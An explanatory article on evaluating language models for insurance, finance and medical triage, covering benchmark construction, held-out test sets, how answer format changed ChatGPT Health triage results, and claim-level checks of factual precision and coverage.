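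The developers used a model to generate the applicants, then had chartered property and casualty underwriters judge whether the tasks and applicants were realistic. At first the underwriters accepted only 55%. They pointed out that a task could suit one applicant and make no sense for another, which the developers hadn't anticipated. To take an invented example, "What limit should we set for the company's vans?" is a good question about a florist but not about an accountant who owns no vehicles. The developers changed how they generated cases so that task and applicant fit together, and acceptance rose to 88%. They kept only the accepted tasks.

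The experts also spent 45 minutes in group sessions reviewing the whole system, including the insurer's guidelines and data. The developers said this removed the need for further rounds of task-by-task review. Checking individual questions wouldn't have revealed a fault in the rules behind all of them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest of the 13 scores, 90.3% in the paper's table and 88.3% in its text, and two models scored only 30%. The more useful result for an insurer is that accuracy fell when the fictional company's own rules led to answers that would surprise someone who knew only general insurance practice. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from nearly 100% on the least surprising tasks to 66% on the most surprising, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 92% to 88%. Current models are stronger than both, so the drop may now be small, but an insurer can find out only by testing a model on its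 own guidelines.

### Tests of financial analysis

Choosing questions is also a problem with financial documents. In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, Mohsin (2025) gave GPT-4, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini Pro, Perplexity and DeepSeek-V2 the business descriptions from 21 annual filings by seven large US technology companies. Each model answered ten open-ended questions per filing, for a total of 1,050 answers. Five people rated every answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance and factual accuracy.

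The average ratings ran from 3.92 to 4.08, and the raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, so the study can't show which model is best. GPT-4 had the highest average rating, while Gemini's answers shared the most words with the reference answers. The raters were engineers rather than financial analysts, and Mohsin cut each passage to about 3,500 tokens to suit the most limited models, a restriction that current models don't need. Flawed questions also contributed to the problem. For example, no answer can be right or wrong for the question printed as "Do your operational problems as not explicitly defined?"

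Benchmarks from 2026 are harder and more carefully built. In Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, models research public companies as a junior analyst would. On November 19, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 with 69.47%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 60.75%. Such totals can combine very different scores on different types of question. In the June version, *Finance Agent v2*, whose scores are not comparable with these, the best models scored above 70% at analyzing earnings, but no model scored above 23% at financial modeling.

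Even a careful benchmark can contain doubtful reference answers. One question in the June version was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. The reference answer was no for both years. One model's answer was that Centene as a whole owed nothing but some of its plans did, and it cited $87.5 million in rebates in Missouri in 2025. This answer lost marks for both years. It correctly stated that insurers owe these rebates state by state, so it was arguably better than the reference.

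Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept some of the ambiguity of real requests in *FrontierFinance*. Their 220 questions come with 11,543 yes-or-no criteria written by finance experts. A system from the researchers' own company met 56.0% of these criteria, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 49.2%. Open-ended work was hardest, with no system scoring above 33% when searching for investments that fit a description, or above 39% when analyzing whole industries and economies.

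*DeepFinance* (Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports the finding most relevant to qualitative accuracy. Its 21 tasks imitate the work behind a company takeover, take a professional 27 hours on average, and include sources that contradict each other. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 57.6% of the criteria, but the differences among the top four systems were too small to rank them. Models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found important evidence and then didn't act on it. A test that checked only the arithmetic, or only whether the evidence appeared, would have missed both faults.

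GPT-6 Astra ranked 31st in Finance Agent, nine points behind the leader. The two benchmarks tested different sets of models with different tools, but a bank that relied on either ranking alone could easily choose the wrong system for its work. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. In August 2026, Vals AI retired *CorpFin*, its private test on long credit agreements, because scores had stopped rising. The best score was 73.19%, and it is unclear whether errors by the models or errors in the reference answers account for the rest.

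### Building a firm's own test set

Public benchmarks can narrow the choice to a few models. A firm then needs its own test cases, starting with real files. It should remove names and other identifying details but leave in the duplicates, bad scans and irrelevant pages, since handling those is part of the task. Experts should then reread each file and list the facts that a summary must contain. This list is a safer reference answer than the past decision, because the underwriter who made that decision may have missed something.

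A random sample will include too few of the cases that matter most. Suppose that 1% of an insurer's applications contain a finding that could do great harm if left out, and that the model leaves it out 10% of the time. A random sample of 300 files would contain about three such cases, and there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that the model would get all three right and the insurer would see no problem. If the insurer instead picks 100 serious files and 200 ordinary ones, it can expect to see about ten of these omissions.

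The insurer then needs to correct the overall error rate, because serious files make up a third of the test but only 1% of the work. Suppose the model fails on 10 of the 100 serious files and 4 of the 200 ordinary ones. The raw error rate is 14/300, or 4.7%. In everyday use, it would be 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.1%. The insurer should report the 10% error rate on serious files separately, because it is the most concerning figure.

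Complaints, overturned decisions and disputed claims are good sources of serious cases, but they include only the problems that somebody noticed. The firm should also find or write a test case for each dangerous error on the severity list it drew up earlier.

Some files should lack information or contradict themselves. The evaluator can easily make these by altering a complete file. The original file of the 46-year-old applicant includes her normal heart test results, and a good summary reports them. In a second version, the evaluator removes the results, and a good summary points out that they are missing. In a third, the family doctor describes the tests as normal in the notes, but a cardiologist describes one of them as abnormal in a letter. The summary should report this conflict rather than accept one doctor's reading. An underwriter should check that the altered files are believable,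 because many of UNDERWRITE's first cases were not.

Finally, the firm should reserve part of the set for a final test and keep it from the developers. If they adjust a model's instructions until it does well on certain files, its score on those files will overstate how well it does on others, as may have happened with Asgari and colleagues' best results. Vals AI publishes only 27 of the 927 questions in the June version of Finance Agent, licenses 450 to customers, and bases its scores on 450 that it keeps private. The insurer in the example could use 40 serious and 100 ordinary files for development and keep the other 60 serious and 100 ordinary files for the final test. All versions of the same applicant's file must go into the same part, or the developers will already have seen the answers to some of the test files.

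The locked part has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. If the model makes no errors on 60 serious files, its true error rate on such files could still be as high as about 5%. The locked part can also be used for only one fair test. Once the developers change the model's instructions in response to its failures, the locked files become part of the development set, and the firm needs new ones.

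## How the answer format changes the result

After choosing the cases, an evaluator has to decide whether the model will pick from a fixed list, such as "accept, refer or decline", or answer in its own words. A fixed list is easy to score because a program can read the choice. Free text is closer to what people receive in practice, but someone then has to assign each answer to a category. In 2026 two research teams disagreed about ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, and much of their disagreement resulted from this choice of format.

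### The original test

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the service within days of its January launch. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and sex, adding an obstacle to getting care, and adding a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". This produced 960 responses.

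Each prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence score and one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

The prompt also told the model to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians set the reference answers from clinical guidelines. Half the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half had two acceptable neighboring levels. The paper's supplement gives these results for the first half:

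| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The service did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies, a result that made the news. The model chose C in all of the under-triaged responses.

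The friend's remark affected the recommendation only where two levels were acceptable. In those cases, the recommendation changed from its baseline in 8 of 240 responses without a remark and 32 of 240 with one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. The raw counts give (32/208) ÷ (8/232), or about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it compares variants of the same vignette, and the recommendation was much easier to change in some vignettes than in others.

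The odds ratio of 11.7 also makes the result sound worse than it was. Some of the remarks were false alarms rather than reassurance, and 19 of the 40 changes were toward more urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the acceptable levels.

The 52% figure represents 33 errors in 64 responses, which covered 16 variants of each of just four vignettes. The vignettes describe two patients: a 36-year-old man whose asthma attack has not properly responded to four uses of his inhaler, and a 23-year-old man with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

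### The reviewers' objections

In the *Peer Review File* published by Nature Medicine, one anonymous reviewer objected that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled what consumers write, and that people in a real emergency are more likely to call 911. The researchers replied that they needed standard wording to isolate the effects of race, sex and the other changes. They also pointed out that the service doesn't turn emergencies away, and that OpenAI's health benchmark includes emergency referrals.

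Another reviewer thought the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write and suggested letting the model answer freely, then mapping its answers to the four levels. The researchers kept the letter answers because they make scoring reproducible. They acknowledged that they hadn't tried any other prompt, and added to the paper's limitations that an answer limited to one letter can't capture hedged advice.

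The same reviewer questioned a headline finding based on four vignettes. In reply, the researchers tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The service answered all 128 prompts correctly. Including these prompts would lower the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither rate describes emergencies in general, because the researchers didn't choose the cases to match those that users bring.

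In the second round, the reviewer added that the service hadn't really faced 960 tests if most of the variations made no difference to its answers. Sixteen near-copies of a vignette carry much less information than sixteen different patients would. The researchers agreed with the reviewer. They also dropped the phrase "Under-triage in consumer-facing artificial intelligence" from the title because they had tested only one product.

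OpenAI's response, according to Pulse, a British publication for family doctors, was that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the service.

### Two replications with opposite results

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran two studies to find out how much of the error rate came from the format. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

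Their first study used 17 new scenarios written by language models under a physician's direction. Five models answered the scenarios under the original study's rules, and also when they were presented as ordinary patient messages with no instructions about how to answer. Two language models then assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels. Average accuracy was 63.6% under the original rules and 70.1% in free text.

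The gap was far larger on one asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format. When they had to pick a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency room, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times, for scores of 0% to 24%. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models scored 100% in both formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore ranked last of the five models in multiple choice but tied with the other four in free text.

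The second study used the original 60 vignettes, without the changes of race, sex and so on, and six models. The researchers rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, with the same facts. "HR 104" in a list of vital signs, for example, became a heart rate of 104 in a sentence. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. The models answered both wordings in both formats, with these accuracies:

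| | Letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

This time the patient's wording with free text did worst. The differences were much larger on the four emergency vignettes. The next table gives the share of responses that recommended the emergency room. Where a cell has two counts, the two graders disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free text | Six models, patient's wording, letter |
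|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 11/16 | 12/12 | 12/12 | 12/12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16/16 | 12/12 | 3/12 or 6/12 | 12/12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 3/16 | 12/12 | 7/12 or 8/12 | 12/12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1/16 | 4/12 | 0/12 | 2/12 |
| **Under-triage rate** | **52%** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

The format that the reviewer suggested to Ramaswamy and colleagues raised the models' error rate from 17% on the original prompt to 50%.

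Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons why free text helped in the first study and hurt in the second. First, the studies used different scenarios, and the first study's ketoacidosis patient was much sicker, with three days of missed insulin and vomiting. Second, the first study changed the model's background instructions together with the answer format, so the two effects can't be separated. Third, graders had to convert free-text answers into a letter, which lost information.

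That third reason alone can't explain the reversal, because graders converted the free text in the first study too. The advice was probably clearer in the first study. A grader is unlikely to misclassify "go to the emergency room", but the second study's emergencies were less obvious, and the models' advice was harder to classify.

### Turning prose into a letter

For the ketoacidosis patient without lab results, a typical free-text answer was to check his glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or he couldn't check. The scale goes from "now" to "within 24 to 48 hours", with no level for "today". The graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it, so they often chose C. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage on the four emergency vignettes got a C.

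When the model must choose a letter, it has to round such advice up or down itself, and on the ketoacidosis vignette it always rounded up to D. When it answers in prose, the grader does the rounding, and graders differ. The researchers also ran the original wording of that vignette without its answer instructions. One grader counted one of the six answers as sending the patient to the emergency room, and the other counted five. The under-triage rate for the same answers is therefore 83% or 17%, depending on the grader.

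A physician then labeled 24 free-text answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the graders' labels. In 15 of them, the physician's label differed from both graders' labels or fell outside the range that the original study accepted. When asked again what the model had literally recommended, the physician agreed with at least one grader every time. But the physician's own view of the right level fell within the accepted range in only 6 of the 15. Much of the remaining disagreement was therefore about which level was medically right, not about what the model had recommended.

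The asthma vignettes matter most, and the physician didn't think they clearly called for the emergency room. If C were acceptable for asthma, the original study's under-triage rate would fall from 33 of 64 to 5 of 64, or 8%. However, this is one physician's opinion against that of three who worked from published guidelines and agreed closely with one another. In the version with test results, the patient's carbon dioxide is slightly raised, which in an asthma attack can mean he is tiring and may soon stop breathing adequately. Ramaswamy and colleagues say no experienced clinician would delay such a case.

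The same problem would arise with the 46-year-old insurance applicant. Suppose a model writes "accept at standard rates if the heart tests were normal, otherwise refer". A grader who has to choose between "accept" and "refer" will leave out half the answer. The advice is good if the test results are missing from the file, but if they are there, the model should have read them.

### Answers that depend on the next message

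A keyword search by Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggested that 60% of the free-text answers made urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and that 37% asked the patient a question. When the advice depends on missing information, a test that stops after one message can't show which advice would apply to the patient.

The ketoacidosis vignettes show this clearly because the fuller version includes the missing reading. The patient's glucose is 320, more than three times the top of the normal range, and his ketones are also high. If he checked both as the model advised, the plan would send him to the emergency room, which is the reference answer. A grader who marks the plan C counts it as a missed emergency. But the plan could still fail, since he might read "get seen today", book an evening appointment and never check.

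Models can also give conditional answers when they should first ask a question. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) is a test in which the patient's information arrives in stages and one of the four correct actions is to ask for more. In an example from the paper, a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT told the user to sit down, listed more than a dozen reasons to call 911, discussed common causes, and only then asked the questions that would have settled what to do.

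When asking was the correct action, the 11 models in that test asked 19% of the time, or 33.5% with a brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented. With the instruction, they chose the right action 74% of the time at the last stage of a case, when they had all the information, but got every stage right in only 35% of cases. A test that used only complete vignettes would have missed most of those errors. These results also depend on a conversion, in which another model reduced each answer to a single action. Two human reviewers agreed with its labels 95% and 85% of the time, and answers that mixed questions with advice were among the hardest to label. The 33.5% figure may therefore understate how often the models asked something useful.

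A test can also let the model hold the whole conversation. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) divides each of 4,041 emergency-department records into what the nurse would know when the patient arrives, what the patient could say if asked, and what emerged only later. The tested model sees the first part and asks questions. A second model plays the patient using the second part, and a checker confirms that the record supports each reply. The evaluator can then tell whether a wrong decision came from failing to ask or from misjudging the answer. But the simulated patient's replies can vary between runs. Fraile Navarro and colleagues would rather write the replies in advance, though they haven't yet run such a test.

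### What each study can support

The original study remains good evidence about one product in one format. The format can't fully explain the asthma result. Given the same prompt with test results included, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in 3 of 16 responses, while the six other models did so in 12 of 12. The most likely reason is that the service ran on a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. Its written explanations also match the answer letters it gave. It described the raised carbon dioxide as an early warning, then wrote that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure".

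Another of its findings doesn't depend on the letters. In one vignette, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The service showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 variants without laboratory results, and in none of the 16 that added normal results. Normal blood tests don't make someone less suicidal, so at least one of these behaviors was wrong.

The study can't give a general rate of missed emergencies or predict what happens in a conversation. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would fare worse because they leave out information. That may be true, but their data don't show it for emergencies. Under-triage was 47% with symptoms alone and 56% with the extra findings, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

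The replication is also limited because its three emergency rates rest on the same two patients and it did not test ChatGPT Health itself. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing their 17% with ChatGPT Health's answers to the same unmodified vignettes, where it missed one of four emergencies. That comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should, because those four answers include the only one of its 16 responses to the symptoms-only asthma case that recommended the emergency room.

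The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so the researchers can't tell how much of the difference in scores came from different advice and how much from the format alone. They have softened their conclusion accordingly. In an earlier title they attributed the results to format, "not model capability", which they have since changed to "not only model capability".

### How to test a format's effect

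An evaluator can measure the effect by running the same cases in matched formats and changing one thing at a time. The simplest design combines two wordings with two answer formats, as in the second study. There, switching from the original prompt to the patient's wording with free text lowers accuracy by 3.1 points. But free text lowers accuracy by only about one point with the original wording and by nearly six with the patient's. The effect of each change depends on the other, so all four combinations are necessary.

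An expert who hasn't seen any outputs should first check that the rewrites keep every fact and the same urgency. Here the rewrites test the evaluation, though they can also test the model. Everything else should stay the same, including the model version, the background instructions and whether the model can explain its answer. The replication changed this last condition, because its original prompt asked for an explanation and its letter-only prompt forbade one.

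The order of the options can also affect the score, so it should be tested separately. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on the patient-worded vignettes with the four options in every possible order. Gemma 3 4B had scored 55.0% with the original order and 71.7% in free text. It averaged 69.8% across all the orders, so most of the gap between its lettered-option and free-text scores came from the original order. The other two models did slightly worse when the order varied.

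An evaluator can separate a change in advice from a change in scoring by letting the model answer freely and then asking it, in the same conversation, to choose a letter. Graders label the free answer without seeing the letter. If the label and the letter differ, the evaluator can read that answer to see why. The graders need labels for conditional answers and for answers that make no recommendation. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, includes a label for answers that make no recommendation, which applied to 2 of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 answers. For conditional answers, the evaluator should write the patient's reply in advance, send it, and score the advice that follows.

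Evaluators should compare the two formats case by case. Suppose an insurer runs 100 past applications in both formats, and the model gets 74 right in both, 12 right only when it picks from a list, 4 right only in free text, and 10 wrong in both. Its accuracy is 86% with the list and 78% in free text. Only the 16 cases where the results differ help show whether the format matters. If the format made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time, so the insurer needs more cases before it can be confident. An underwriter should also read the free-text answers in the 12 cases the model got right only with the list. If most of them say "accept if the heart tests were normal" and the results were in the file, the list was hiding a real fault, because the model could pick the right option without checking the results.

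## Checking facts, omissions and misleading wholes

The usual shortcut for scoring free text is to measure how similar it is to a reference answer, but two good summaries of the same file may have almost no sentences in common.

### Why overlap and similarity scores fail

ROUGE, the best-known overlap score, is the share of words or short runs of words in the reference that also appear in the model's text. Suppose the reference summary for the 46-year-old applicant contains the sentence "The heart tests after that visit were normal."

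| Model's sentence | Reference words it contains | ROUGE for single words |
|---|---|---|
| "The heart tests after that visit were not normal." | 8 of 8 | 1.0 |
| "Her cardiac results came back clear." | 0 of 8 | 0.0 |

The false sentence scores 1, the maximum, while the true sentence scores 0. Some versions of ROUGE also penalize extra words, but that lowers the false sentence's score only to 0.94.

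BERTScore was designed to handle synonyms. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words with related meanings get similar numbers. The score pairs each word with its closest match in the other text and averages the similarities. This lets "cardiac" match "heart", but it also lets many words match that shouldn't. *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* (Liu and Kolachalama, 2026) used embeddings to compare medical details and found that "39.1°C" and "90°C" passed as similar, as did "965 ng/ml" and "83 mg/ml", which differ by a factor of about 86,000.

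In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) ran into these problems when testing six small open models at Lausanne University Hospital. They first tried to score the models' suggested diagnoses and treatments automatically by comparing them with doctors' notes. The notes were terse and full of local abbreviations, so even a good suggestion shared few words with them. The team dropped automatic scoring for this task and had three clinicians rate the models on ten neurology cases, where no model reached "satisfied" on any criterion.

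Clinicians and three embedding models evaluated language models' translations of discharge letters into English. All three embedding models ranked Phi4 first, but the clinicians rated it only "neutral" and were satisfied with three other models. They found invented content in two of Phi4's 20 translations and in none of Mistral-small's, which the embeddings had ranked third. Both methods ranked the same model last, and the clinicians found invented content in 11 of its 20 translations. Similarity scores can therefore identify a very bad model, but they are a poor way to choose among the rest.

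The hospital kept using ROUGE to score summaries because its clinicians didn't have time to read them. Meditron3 had the highest raw score, 0.287, but its summaries averaged 412 words instead of the requested length of about 300, and longer texts contain more of the reference's words by chance. It fell to third after a penalty for length.

*INSEva*, the Chinese insurance benchmark, compared ROUGE with a method that checks answers claim by claim. Insurance experts rated 392 answers for completeness. The claim-by-claim scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the experts' ratings. ROUGE's correlation was −0.17, meaning that answers the experts found more complete tended to get slightly lower ROUGE scores.

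### Checking one claim at a time

The claim-by-claim method took its current form in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which asked models to write biographies of 183 people, split each biography into statements containing one piece of information each, and checked the statements against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 such statements on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported statements with unsupported ones. A grader marking whole sentences would have had to call each of these mixed sentences either right or wrong.

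In insurance, medicine and finance, evaluators check the text against the customer's or patient's file instead of Wikipedia. They first split the text into claims. Each claim should make sense alone, with names in place of pronouns, and should keep any "not", "possibly", date or unit. Models often do the splitting, and they can get it wrong. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital summary that listed several tests and then several conditions the tests had ruled out. The model splitting it claimed that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound can't detect.

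The score also depends on how finely a model splits the text into claims. If one of five claims is false, the score is 0.8. If another model splits each of the four true claims in two, the same text scores 8/9, or 0.89. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some models produced up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. Scores are therefore comparable only if the same model split the texts, with the same instructions.

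The next step is to find the passages in the file that bear on each claim. VeriFact, the system Chung and colleagues built, also splits the patient's record into facts, then retrieves the ones most relevant to each claim. It did best with 50 facts per claim, the most the team's hardware allowed, and missed the evidence more often with fewer.

The evaluator then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported (the file doesn't settle it). Even a plausible claim needs evidence. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) instructs its checker to accept "elevated BP" if the conversation with the patient includes a high reading, but to reject a reasonable diagnosis that nobody mentioned. The checker must also count phrases such as "Not documented" as supported in every case, which is risky because a summary with the line "heart test results: not documented" would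 pass even if the results were in the file.

Splitting a summary into separate claims can hide a wrong reason. In one of VeriFact's examples, the summary attributed a patient's breathing tube to worsening septic shock, but the nurses' notes attributed it to a procedure. VeriFact correctly rejected the claim. If the splitting step had produced "he had a breathing tube" and "he had septic shock", both would probably have passed. To prevent this, *MedSNIP* (2026), a benchmark for checking medical answers, has instructions to split a list of three side effects into three claims but keep a chain of causes in a clinical case together.

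The last step starts from the file. The evaluator lists the facts the reader needs, ideally before seeing any output, and checks which of them appear in the text. This gives two scores:

- Factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the text
- Coverage = needed facts that appear in the text ÷ all needed facts

### The invented case, scored

The summary of the 46-year-old applicant makes eight factual claims. It says that she is 46, has high blood pressure, receives treatment for it, visited an emergency department, did so once, went because of chest pain, made three late loan payments, and made them in 2024. The file supports all eight, so factual precision is 8/8, or 1.0. The recommendation to refer her isn't a factual claim, so the evaluator judges it separately.

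An underwriter lists ten facts that she would need:

| Needed fact | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| The applicant wants income protection insurance | No |
| She is 46 | Yes |
| She has high blood pressure | Yes |
| She receives treatment for it | Yes |
| She went to an emergency department once with chest pain | Yes |
| She had heart tests after that visit | No |
| All the tests were normal | **No** |
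| She made three late loan payments | Yes |
| They were in 2024 | Yes |
| She has since repaid what she owed | No |

Coverage is 6/10, or 0.6. The emergency visit counts as three claims but only one needed fact, which is fine because the two scores have separate denominators.

Coverage detects the problem that precision missed, but a score of 0.6 doesn't measure how serious it is. Suppose a second summary also scores 0.6. It includes the heart tests, their normal results and the repayment, but leaves out the type of insurance, the applicant's age, her blood pressure treatment and the year of the late payments. The underwriter could find two of the missing facts on the application form and would be much less likely to suspect heart disease. The decision depends on the normal heart test results, so the evaluator should set a rule in advance that any summary without them fails, whatever its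 coverage.

### How often clinicians and VeriFact agree

To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians check 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, with three clinicians per statement. This took 1,618 hours. On summaries written by a model, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final verdict on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. The clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims.

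These figures are weak evidence that a checker can find errors. Most claims in the model-written summaries were supported, so a checker that approved everything would also have agreed with the clinicians most of the time. Agreement on errors was much lower, at 34% among the three clinicians where at least one of them had marked a single claim as not supported. When two of three graders agree, one of the three possible pairs matches, which counts as 33% agreement, so the clinicians can't often have all rejected the same claim. Their disagreement makes it hard to know how well any checker finds errors.

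VeriFact also treats everything in the patient's record as true, including old mistakes that a doctor has since corrected. It checks only what the text contains, so it can't find omissions.

### Who decides which facts are needed

In a study by Grolleau and colleagues, physicians chose three facts for each of 30 hospital patients that a good discharge summary had to include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. GPT-4o included 48% of these facts when it wrote the summary in one step, and 65% when it wrote a draft and then revised it after reading each progress note in turn. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones probably omit less. Choosing three facts per patient is little work for a physician, but this method can't detect whether a summary omits any other important fact.

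The team also checked whether the summaries contradicted the key facts. In one case, doctors had switched a patient from one blood thinner to another, and the summary said only that they had started the second drug. A doctor relying on the summary wouldn't learn that the patient had already been taking a blood thinner, or think to ask whether it had failed.

Using a doctor's own summary as the list of needed facts saves work, but the summary may include facts that are missing from the model's input. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) extracted 33,522 facts from 200 physicians' discharge summaries and could trace only 6,301 of them, or 18.8%, to the notes that the models received. The rest included decisions made at discharge and things the physician knew from elsewhere.

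Llama-3.3-70B included 2,091 of the traceable facts and 516 of the others. It covered 8% of everything the physicians wrote and 33% of the facts it could have found. The second figure is the fair one, but it is still poor, since the model left out 4,210 facts that were in its notes and that a physician had thought worth including. The traceable share of 18.8% is probably lower than it would be in an ordinary hospital because, as Chung and colleagues explain, the public data set both teams used has notes from intensive care but not from other wards.

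For a recommendation, the needed facts are the patient's details that should have influenced the advice. Liu and Kolachalama's method, EntQA, finds these automatically. It picks out the medical terms in the patient's history and in the model's answer. Two terms match if their embeddings are similar enough and they share at least 30% of their words. The score is the fraction of terms in the history that have a match in the answer.

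In one of their cases, a very short-sighted 47-year-old man suddenly and painlessly lost the sight in one eye two years after cataract surgery. The correct diagnosis was a detached retina. One answer with this diagnosis matched every detail of his history except "emergency room" and scored 0.875. Answers that scored about 0.5 to 0.62 often attributed the sight loss to an infection from the surgery. Some of these ignored the "2 years" and treated the operation as recent.

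EntQA is better at comparing models than at judging single answers. Across seven models of different sizes, all from the Qwen 2.5 family, a model's average EntQA score correlated with its accuracy at 0.71 to 0.93 on five sets of exam questions. BERTScore's correlation was negative on all five. But for individual answers, EntQA's correlation with correctness was never above 0.1.

The matching rule has obvious flaws. "Hypertension" and "high blood pressure" don't match because they share no words, while "chest pain" and "no chest pain" probably do. The method also gives "emergency room" the same weight as "cataract surgery". It is most useful for giving a reviewer a list of details to check, because a missing "2 years" is easy to interpret once somebody has noticed it.

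### Inventions, wrong figures and guesses

The scores of individual models show INSEva's trade-off between faithfulness and completeness. INSEva calculates both in the same way as factual precision and coverage, using up to 20 statements per answer. GPT-4o, which answers without a long reasoning stage, scored 82.3% for faithfulness and 81.0% for completeness. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length first, scored 74.5% and 87.8%. It included more of what the customer needed, but the documents did not support about a quarter of its statements.

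Some of those statements may have been true, since reasoning models add general knowledge. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because another model, Doubao-1.5, beat GPT-4o on both scores. INSEva advises insurers to put faithfulness first, arguing that a customer may buy the wrong policy because of an invented term. That makes sense for explaining a policy, but it is bad advice for summarizing an applicant's file, where omitting a normal test result can do just as much harm.

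Claims can be plausible but unsupported. For example, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano invented products in more than half of the recommendation tasks in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*. These were common insurance products, such as equipment breakdown cover, that the fictional insurer didn't sell, so a checker that relied on general knowledge of insurance would have seen nothing wrong.

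The developers first tried general-purpose detectors, which used a language model to look for any kind of invention. These caught most inventions but raised many false alarms, often by labeling faulty reasoning as invented fact. Because answers with inventions are usually a minority, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain an invention, and a detector catches 45 of them but also flags 10% of the other 950. It raises 140 alarms, of which 95, or about two-thirds, are false. Reviewers will soon stop reading the alarms carefully.

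The developers solved this with a narrower detector that lists every product named in an answer and checks each against the six kinds of insurance the company sells. It was right more than 95% of the time on a balanced set of 50 examples. It sometimes flagged "commercial auto", which is listed in the guidelines as "auto", so the developers corrected those cases with a simple rule. An insurer can build similar checks wherever it has a complete list of valid answers, such as its products, exclusions or branch offices.

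Financial text needs a narrow check of a different kind, because a figure can be copied correctly and still be wrong in its new context. These examples are invented:

| Error | In the company's accounts | In the model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | Operating profit of $300,000 for six months | "Annual operating profit is $300,000" |
| Wrong unit | Debt of 4,200, in a table headed "$ thousands" | "The company owes $4,200" |
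| Wrong entity | The parent company holds $9 million in cash | "The borrower holds $9 million in cash", when the borrower is a subsidiary |

The first error could lead a bank to refuse the company a loan. Suppose the company would have to repay $400,000 a year, and the bank requires an annual operating profit of at least 1.25 times that amount. The model's figure gives a ratio of 0.75, so the bank refuses. If the second half of the year is like the first, the real ratio is $600,000/$400,000, or 1.5, and the company qualifies.

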